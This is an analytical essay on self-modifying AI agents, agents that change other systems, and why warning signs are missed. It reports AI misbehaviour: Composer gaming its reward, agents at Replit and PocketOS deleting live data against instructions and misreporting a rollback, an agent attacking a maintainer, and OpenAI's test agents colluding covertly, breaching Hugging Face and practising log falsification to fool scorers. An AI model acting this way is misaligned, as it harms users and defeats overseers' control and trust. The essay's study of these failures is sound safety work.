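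Even accurate memories can mislead an AI agent. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored facts about users' personalities, such as a liking for saving money, and gave agents professional tasks to which those facts were irrelevant. Across eight models, the stored preferences led to worse tool settings in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. These rates are also high by design, because the researchers refined their 105 scenarios to produce this effect.

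An agent can also lose important instructions. When a long task produces more text than they can hold at once, many agents compress the earlier part. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that this can silently delete safety instructions from the start of the task, because an instruction that has not come up recently looks unimportant.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that revise themselves with otherwise identical agents that do not. The agents worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 files of email, calendars, health records and finances. Each self-revising agent did five ordinary tasks, after which it could change its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched off self-revision and gave both kinds of agent five new tasks that could be completed safely.

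The self-revising agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. But they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of them, while the unchanged agents never did. The self-revising agents had often turned a useful shortcut into a general rule. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

The contrast between 43.9% and zero overstates the danger, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the unchanged agent passed and the self-revising one failed. Across all the tasks they tried during that search, the self-revising agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). These are still not everyday failure rates, but they give a fairer comparison and suggest that self-revision made failures about a third more common.

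Tools caused unsafe behaviour in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. A program that read one model's reasoning caught about 90% of the harmful answers that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool can be harmless even when the tool itself is faulty. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes how such a fault can spread when an agent completes a task unsafely, counts it as a success and saves the method as a skill.

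### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Real AI systems cannot produce such proofs in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

The system started with one simple programming agent. In each round it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent analysed records of its own performance, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then gave the resulting agent a programming test and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, and only the code around it changed.

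After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on repairs to real software, up from 20%. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Much of the gain on SWE-bench remained when the researchers switched the agent to a different model.

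The archive mattered because some changes made the agent worse. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. Zhang and colleagues kept the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that changes selected only for test scores could introduce unwanted behaviour and amplify it over generations. A successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), similarly warns that a faulty edit can persist in descendants. Its developers did no dedicated safety audit of the agents it produced.

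### The case for self-modification

A system that never changes gradually becomes outdated, and its users have to repeat themselves. Self-modification lets an agent adapt to a particular person or workplace better than any central update can. The higher completion rate in the experiments by Das and colleagues is a real benefit, even though it came with more unsafe behaviour.

Unsupervised self-modification can also lower costs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, had an AI agent write and debug a library of code for a two-armed robot without human involvement. The finished code succeeded in 70.24% of attempts on a benchmark of 42 tasks and needed no AI model while the robot was running. The agent could add a change only if it improved results without making performance on other tasks worse. The code was frozen before the robot used it, which makes self-modification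 much safer because the version in use is the one that passed the tests. Savings are not guaranteed, however. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees.

Repairs can also be faster. Cursor, a programming software company, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release a new version every five hours. In a trial, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor has used a similar method on the model that completes code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

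Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward.

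Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users notice when a model fails them. This is true of broken code, but less true of faults that users enjoy. OpenAI found, for example, that ChatGPT users rewarded flattery.

### How far products really change themselves

In 2026, most of the important changes to AI products still come from their makers, but memory is a large exception. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard component of agents in commercial use. As a result, many products already behave differently after months with a user than they did when their makers tested them.

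Agents that write their own instructions and skills are also in use, especially open-source ones. Lin and colleagues compared two of them, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw held each new skill in a queue until the user approved it, while Hermes accepted skills it wrote itself and, by default, did not run its security scanner on them.

Continued training still depends on the system's maker. Cursor updates Composer very quickly, using software that collects the data, calculates each change to the weights, tests the result and releases it. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each version. At one version every five hours, the fifty updates in the earlier example would take less than eleven days. Systems that rewrite their own code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, seem to remain mostly in research.

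### The operator's negligence or the method's fault?

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a long post attacking him. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what the agent's anonymous operator later said publicly.

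The agent took its personality from a file that included the instruction "Don't stand down" and ended with an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned. The operator did not know when that line, or another about free speech, was added. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others. He puts the chance that the agent acted on its own at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was posing as an AI at 5%.

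If the agent acted alone, the operator was negligent no matter who wrote the lines. The operator described giving it "five to ten word replies with min supervision", had told it to answer comments without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack. Saving a dated copy of the file after each change would have taken almost no effort and would have shown what the agent had altered. But OpenClaw's makers share the responsibility, because its standard file also contains text inviting the agent to edit it. That invitation is hard to reconcile with the approval queue that Lin and colleagues describe, though the queue may not have covered this file, or the operator may have used a different version or settings.

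An operator's responsibility for harmful self-modification depends on how much of it careful supervision could have prevented. *DoppelVet* (2026) suggests that supervision can prevent a great deal. In its experiment, agents modified themselves over ten rounds, each building on the last. Without checks, 47% of runs adopted at least one harmful change. When a program compared each new version with its predecessor before accepting it, fewer than 1% did. If such results hold outside the laboratory, an operator who runs no checks is plainly careless.

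In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards only halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, and rejected 16.5% of the real improvements. The tests used to choose updates agreed with later performance only about 56% of the time. Letting the system write its own tests is even riskier. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that such tests can favour a new version that performs worse in use.

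Some of the fault therefore lies in the method, and even an operator who tests carefully may miss a harmful change. But the operator chooses whether to use the method, which parts of the system may change, and how much damage the system could do before someone checks it. In 2016 Microsoft could say that it had little experience to draw on. Since Shao and colleagues published their results in September 2025, operators have had a specific warning about letting an agent rewrite itself for months without retesting it.

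## What happens when AI agents change other systems without a human check?

AI agents change other people's software far more often than they rewrite themselves. Programming agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor write code, run commands and manage servers, usually with all the permissions of the person who started them.

When people made these changes, a colleague often read each one before release, and a programmer's account allowed only certain actions. People also had a moment to reconsider before typing a command that deletes data. All of these checks can disappear with an agent, which may produce more code than colleagues can read, inherit permissions it does not need, and send a destructive command within seconds.

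### More code, fewer readers

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure similar to Anthropic's for the share of code that OpenAI's models wrote or co-wrote (*RSI Is the New AGI*).

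The amount of code has grown too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. OpenAI describes a project that agents built from scratch to about a million lines in five months. If one person read 400 lines an hour, reading it all once would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

These figures do not show how much of the code people read. Google says its engineers approve AI-written code, but approval can mean anything from reading the code closely to just clicking a button.

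The evidence is better for public code on GitHub, where programmers propose each change in a "pull request" and merge it if they accept it. Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about coding agents, summarises a study in which a single developer both reviewed and committed the work in 78.9% of agents' pull requests. Amplifying, which tracks Codex, found a review record for only 3.5% of Codex's merged pull requests. In samples from company-owned or more popular projects, a person had reviewed 28.6%. Many programmers read code on their own computers and leave no record, so these figures understate how much they read, but they do suggest that a second reader is now uncommon.

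Automated review only partly makes up for the lack of a human check. Anthropic estimated in hindsight that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that reached its live systems (Vaughan, 2026, *The 80% Threshold*).

It is less clear whether AI-written code fails more often. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders, 81% of whom reported an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits if managers worry about bugs. The 81% figure also lacks a comparison with human-written code, and many large companies would probably report an outage linked to that over the same period.

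Vaughan (2026) reports in *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* that, in a study of 110,000 pull requests from real code repositories, about half of the lines people added were still unchanged after three days, compared with well under half of the lines added by the coding agent Codex. Code that programmers soon rewrite isn't necessarily faulty, though, because agents also make rewriting easier.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times to compare those that had adopted agents with those that had not yet. After adoption, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more updates needed revision. This suggests that agents' code has more problems when it reaches review, but also that reviewers at these firms were catching some of them. The study did not measure outages.

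### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

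Replit had given the agent access to the live data, because its applications used a single database for both testing and real customers. Lemkin had not realised this. He was relying on the freeze, which was only text in a conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's platform could not enforce it. A separate test database would have prevented the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating test databases from live ones. Its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation.

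Replit was negligent not to separate test data from live data, which is a familiar precaution. Lemkin had seen the agent break the freeze repeatedly, so he had good reason to make his own copy of the data. But companies like Replit promise that people can build software without being programmers, so Replit could not expect its customers to check how it had arranged the databases.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

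The Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro agent make changes without supervision. Kiro chose to delete and recreate a system that customers used, which caused a 13-hour outage (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*).

Amazon blames "user error", a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could happen with any tool or manual action. It says the fault affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. Its statement does not mention any lost data. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

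Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion, and requiring a second person's approval probably would have too. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the incident.

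Even if Amazon's account is right, the company was negligent as well as the engineer. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had also set a goal for 80% of staff to use AI coding tools every week. A company that pushes its engineers to use agents should first check what those agents can do.

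### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a version of the system used for testing, when it met a problem with a login credential.
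2. It searched for another credential and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file.
3. It used the token to tell Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume.
4. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, along with the backups stored in it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that more limited tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

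A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, as would storing the token where the agent could not read it. Railway could also have delayed the deletion. Its website already gave people 48 hours to undo one, but its API, the interface that programs use, did not. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted documentation that warned of this.

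Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway recovered the missing data the next day, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

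When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. Its answer, like Grok's replies about a "rogue employee", is weak evidence of what went wrong. But Crane says that both Cursor's standing instructions and his own project's rules did prohibit destructive commands, and neither stopped the agent.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission before each risky action gives a human the chance to check it, but people who see many requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

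Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests.

An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

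Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. These counts follow from its published totals:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, the testers would have stopped only six that auto mode missed.

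Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Auto mode did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

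Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop it either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, one interviewee described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and often found several causes in one report. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 reports, the model's mistakes to 168 and failures of user review to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 77, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools did not cover ordinary commands, so an agent blocked from deleting a file with a tool could still delete it with a command. Users could not fully recover their data in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. People are more likely to report disasters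 than small mistakes, so the share among all incidents is probably lower.

### User, vendor or model?

Amazon's defence is that a badly set permission is the user's fault, whatever tool uses it. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system by hand, but would have been less likely to, because people usually know which systems customers depend on. Abdelwahab concedes that an agent often lacks this knowledge. Permissions that are safe for a careful engineer may therefore be unsafe for an agent, and whoever introduces the agent should review them.

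Crane mainly blames the vendors, Cursor and Railway. He argues that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard, and that the systems receiving an agent's commands must enforce limits themselves. His case and Lemkin's both support this, since each agent broke clear instructions.

A model's developer can be negligent, though the model itself can't. Before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic had recorded cases in which Claude searched for other credentials after a login error or tried to alter a live database. It built auto mode to block such actions in its own product, Claude Code, but Crane was using Cursor. Anthropic had also described the problem in its safety report on Opus 4.6, so Cursor could have known about it and added a similar check.

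These claims can all be partly right. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat an incident as a chain of causes, including how developers built the agent, what access it had and what it misinterpreted. Different people can prevent an incident at different points in the chain, so one party's mistake does not excuse another's.

A tool's design can encourage users to approve everything, which looks careless. Most approval requests in commercial products show a bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a dense script and included an option to turn off requests for that whole type of edit. Similarly, the Therac-25's operator got used to pressing the key to proceed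 because the machine often paused without explanation.

The main objection is that adults can choose speed over safety, and Claude Code's option to skip all permission requests has "dangerously" in its name. But Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests turned off, so vendors can easily foresee this behaviour and should design for it.

Users pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and prompts the user in advance mainly about sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. So vendors don't always have to choose between constant requests and no checks.

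In the PocketOS case, Crane should have kept a recent backup somewhere other than Railway. But Railway bears more of the blame, because its documentation described the danger and its website already had a delay to guard against it. Railway added the same delay to its API within days of the deletion.

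## Why do people who see the warning signs fail to act?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking the rules six weeks before the break-in and had since investigated two alarms, whereas the founder of PocketOS did not know what his token could do.

### What people at OpenAI saw and decided

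The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents that should have worked alone passed messages to one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, mainly to find ways to cheat on the test.

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI sets out what its staff noticed and did:

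| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
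| 5 July | After the same service failed, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was working | Staff resumed the cyber tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had breached its systems (the agents did this on 11–13 July) | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
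| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, and then to Hugging Face credentials the agents had collected | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance. Rebuilding the service then incidentally wiped the board, which removed the evidence. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

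*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, about eight weeks after its own team first saw the behaviour.

The delay probably also affected the model that led the attack, a research model OpenAI never meant to release. This model was trained while agents could use the message board and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to it, and that training reinforced some elaborate kinds of cheating. The fault did more damage the longer training ran, as happened with OpenAI's reversed sign in 2019.

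OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The company's blog post, published the same day, says "should have", which comes close to admitting negligence.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI attributes the incident to several causes. The models had learned to cheat, to persist with hopeless tasks and to adopt other agents' goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company also used monitors to read models' reasoning in much of its other work but had not extended them to these tests, and it admits that it responded poorly to early warnings.

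For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, and a simpler cheat they had already found would have worked.

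The researchers' remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the public account of what staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that this account includes none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff on 27 June misread the alert, lacked authority to stop the test or thought stopping it would cost too much. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

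Some OpenAI employees blame pressure to release models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures, according to a passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

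The emails are strong evidence because the newspaper saw them, and because the weak monitoring of tests they described turned out to matter. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less certain, since it comes from the two unnamed employees. In November 2026, researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic made similar complaints, accusing their managers of putting the race to build AI ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

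Other critics call the incident plain human error. Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that the real problem is "OpenAI's sloppiness", because a system built to hack into servers did just that. The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting on its own takes some of the blame off the company.

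Mowshowitz objects to treating the problem as "mostly prosaic", and the agents' recorded reasoning supports him. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was probably outside the scope of their task and attacked it anyway. Others saw the same message board, called the attack unethical and refused to join, so the test's instructions did not dictate the attack. Agents also practised falsifying the records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found small successful trials in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

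Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, blames both the company's poor security and its careless training, which produced models inclined to behave this way (杨). This is the most convincing view, because the models misbehaved and the company's decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July let the misbehaviour continue. The misbehaviour doesn't excuse the company, because its staff had seen it twice by 27 June. If the executives understood the emailed warning and went ahead anyway, part of the failure goes beyond negligence as Scott and Yampolskiy define it.

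### Automation bias and falling vigilance

People who rely on automated systems can overlook warnings because of automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output, or the lack of an alert, more weight than other evidence. They may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow the system's bad advice when their own instruments contradict it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft and watched a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event that the gauges showed, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, its users followed it about 65% of the time. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded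 in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that experts are also susceptible and that simple practice does not cure the problem.

Attention also fades when little happens. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a clock face in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They noticed 10–15% fewer of the jumps after about half an hour. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

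Automation bias could help explain the two weeks after OpenAI rebuilt the service. No alert led anyone to the agents between 7 and 19 July, and staff may have taken this to mean that the repair had worked. Automation bias does not explain the advice of 27 June, because the automated alert that day was right and the responders investigated it. They probably had trouble interpreting what they found. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so tracing an alert to such a test can make the activity seem harmless.

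### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in November 2019.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. At each change it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake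 hard. Uber's system also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

The Uber operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

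Five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller warned executives by email that the cars were routinely in accidents and that some operators were poorly trained, The Information later reported.

Both the operator and Uber were negligent. Psychologists had known for 70 years that people are bad at watching for rare events, yet Uber gave that job to one person at night. Putting a second person in the car, as Uber did again after the crash, was an obvious precaution. An AI company takes a similar risk when it relies on a single engineer to watch thousands of mostly uneventful test runs.

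### Unclear ownership

People are slower to act when they think someone else might. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talked over an intercom and heard one of the group apparently having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener had reported it, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it too.

Those students were strangers with no assigned duties, so the result may not apply to an on-call team whose job is to respond. A more specific form of the problem fits OpenAI better, because the company says agents' behaviour does not always fall neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams.

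A security engineer who finds an intruder in an internal service will naturally look for the weakness the intruder used, close it and restore the service. OpenAI's responders did this competently in early July. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers want, would be more likely to ask why separate agents were cooperating and whether they would try again. Answering those questions required someone to connect the sightings of late May and 27 June with the compromise of 5 July, and apparently nobody had that job.

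### Normalisation of deviance

People can also get used to a warning sign. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. Engineers first found damage to a ring in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and flew again. Each later flight that came back with damaged rings seemed to confirm this judgment, so they accepted more damage over time. Diane Vaughan argues that they were mostly following NASA's rules, and that each step looked to them like sound engineering.

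The night before the launch, with temperatures around freezing in the forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer recommended waiting. They thought cold made the rings stiff, but they had trouble proving it, partly because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and some of those had flown in warm weather. The presidential commission on the accident later included the undamaged flights:

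| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage to the O-rings in these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| Below 66°F | 4 | 4 |

The manufacturer's managers overruled their engineers. Nobody told NASA's most senior launch officials about the dispute.

OpenAI's staff had many chances to get used to models cheating. The company says reward hacking is a common problem that occurs in all leading language models, and that most instances are simple shortcuts. A team that sees agents look up answers every week might well regard a message board as another shortcut. On 27 June, the on-call staff found agents using a service in a way nobody intended and judged that the run could continue.

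This remains a guess, because OpenAI has not published what the staff were thinking. Pressure to ship is a competing explanation. Staff under pressure might have thought the behaviour dangerous and carried on anyway, whereas if deviance had become normal they would have thought it acceptable. The two employees' emails are evidence for pressure at the top of the company, while the advice of 27 June fits normalisation better. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since training people to recognise danger does little good if they already recognise it and their managers overrule them.

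The Challenger launch, the case Diane Vaughan studied, also involved schedule pressure. Critics say her account is too lenient on NASA's managers, who had heard a clear objection from the engineers who knew the booster joint best.

### The 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to more training and testing. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

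The main advantage of OpenAI's rule is that anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. The night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, engineers felt they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, and could not.

A simple calculation shows why this is sensible. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, and C the cost of a pause. If a pause would prevent the loss, it is worth making whenever

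p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and a break-in costs $20 million. Staff should then pause whenever the chance of a break-in is more than 0.1%. If 1 alert in 500 is real, pausing for all 500 costs $10 million and prevents a $20 million loss, even though 499 of the pauses are unnecessary. But a responder who has just stopped the tenth harmless run in a row can look like a nuisance, and a company that judges staff by how many tests they finish will push them to pause too rarely.

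Half an hour also seems fast enough. In July, about two and a half days passed between the first message on the new board and the first theft of data from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

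The events of early summer show two weaknesses in the rule. First, detection was not the main failure, since people received real alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Second, the rule depends heavily on what counts as a false positive. Staff on 27 June traced the alert to a hacking test, and under the new rule a tired engineer might record the same finding as a false positive. It would help to define a false positive as an alert in which no agent crossed a boundary, whatever the purpose of the test.

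OpenAI paused its tests in early July but made the mistake of resuming them after staff had fixed the weakness they knew about. Staff had not asked whether the agents would look for another. A rule about when to stop tests cannot prevent this mistake unless there is an equally strict rule about when to restart them.

### Named decision rights

OpenAI promises clearer rules about which teams must respond to an incident, who may stop a run and who must approve restarting it. This addresses the confusion over ownership more directly than the 30-minute rule does. If the restart on 7 July had required approval from one named person, after hearing from both the security and alignment teams, that person would have been more likely to learn of the earlier sightings.

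Even when it is clear who has authority, warnings can fail to reach them. NASA held formal reviews before each launch, with named officials at every level, yet the dispute about the O-rings did not reach the most senior ones. According to 杨, OpenAI's employees say that the company's president and its head of information security made most day-to-day security decisions. There were apparently people in charge, but the right information had not reached them. Giving people the authority to decide works better if staff must also report certain facts to them, such as any unauthorised contact between agents, even when staff think the facts unimportant.

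### The right to stop the line

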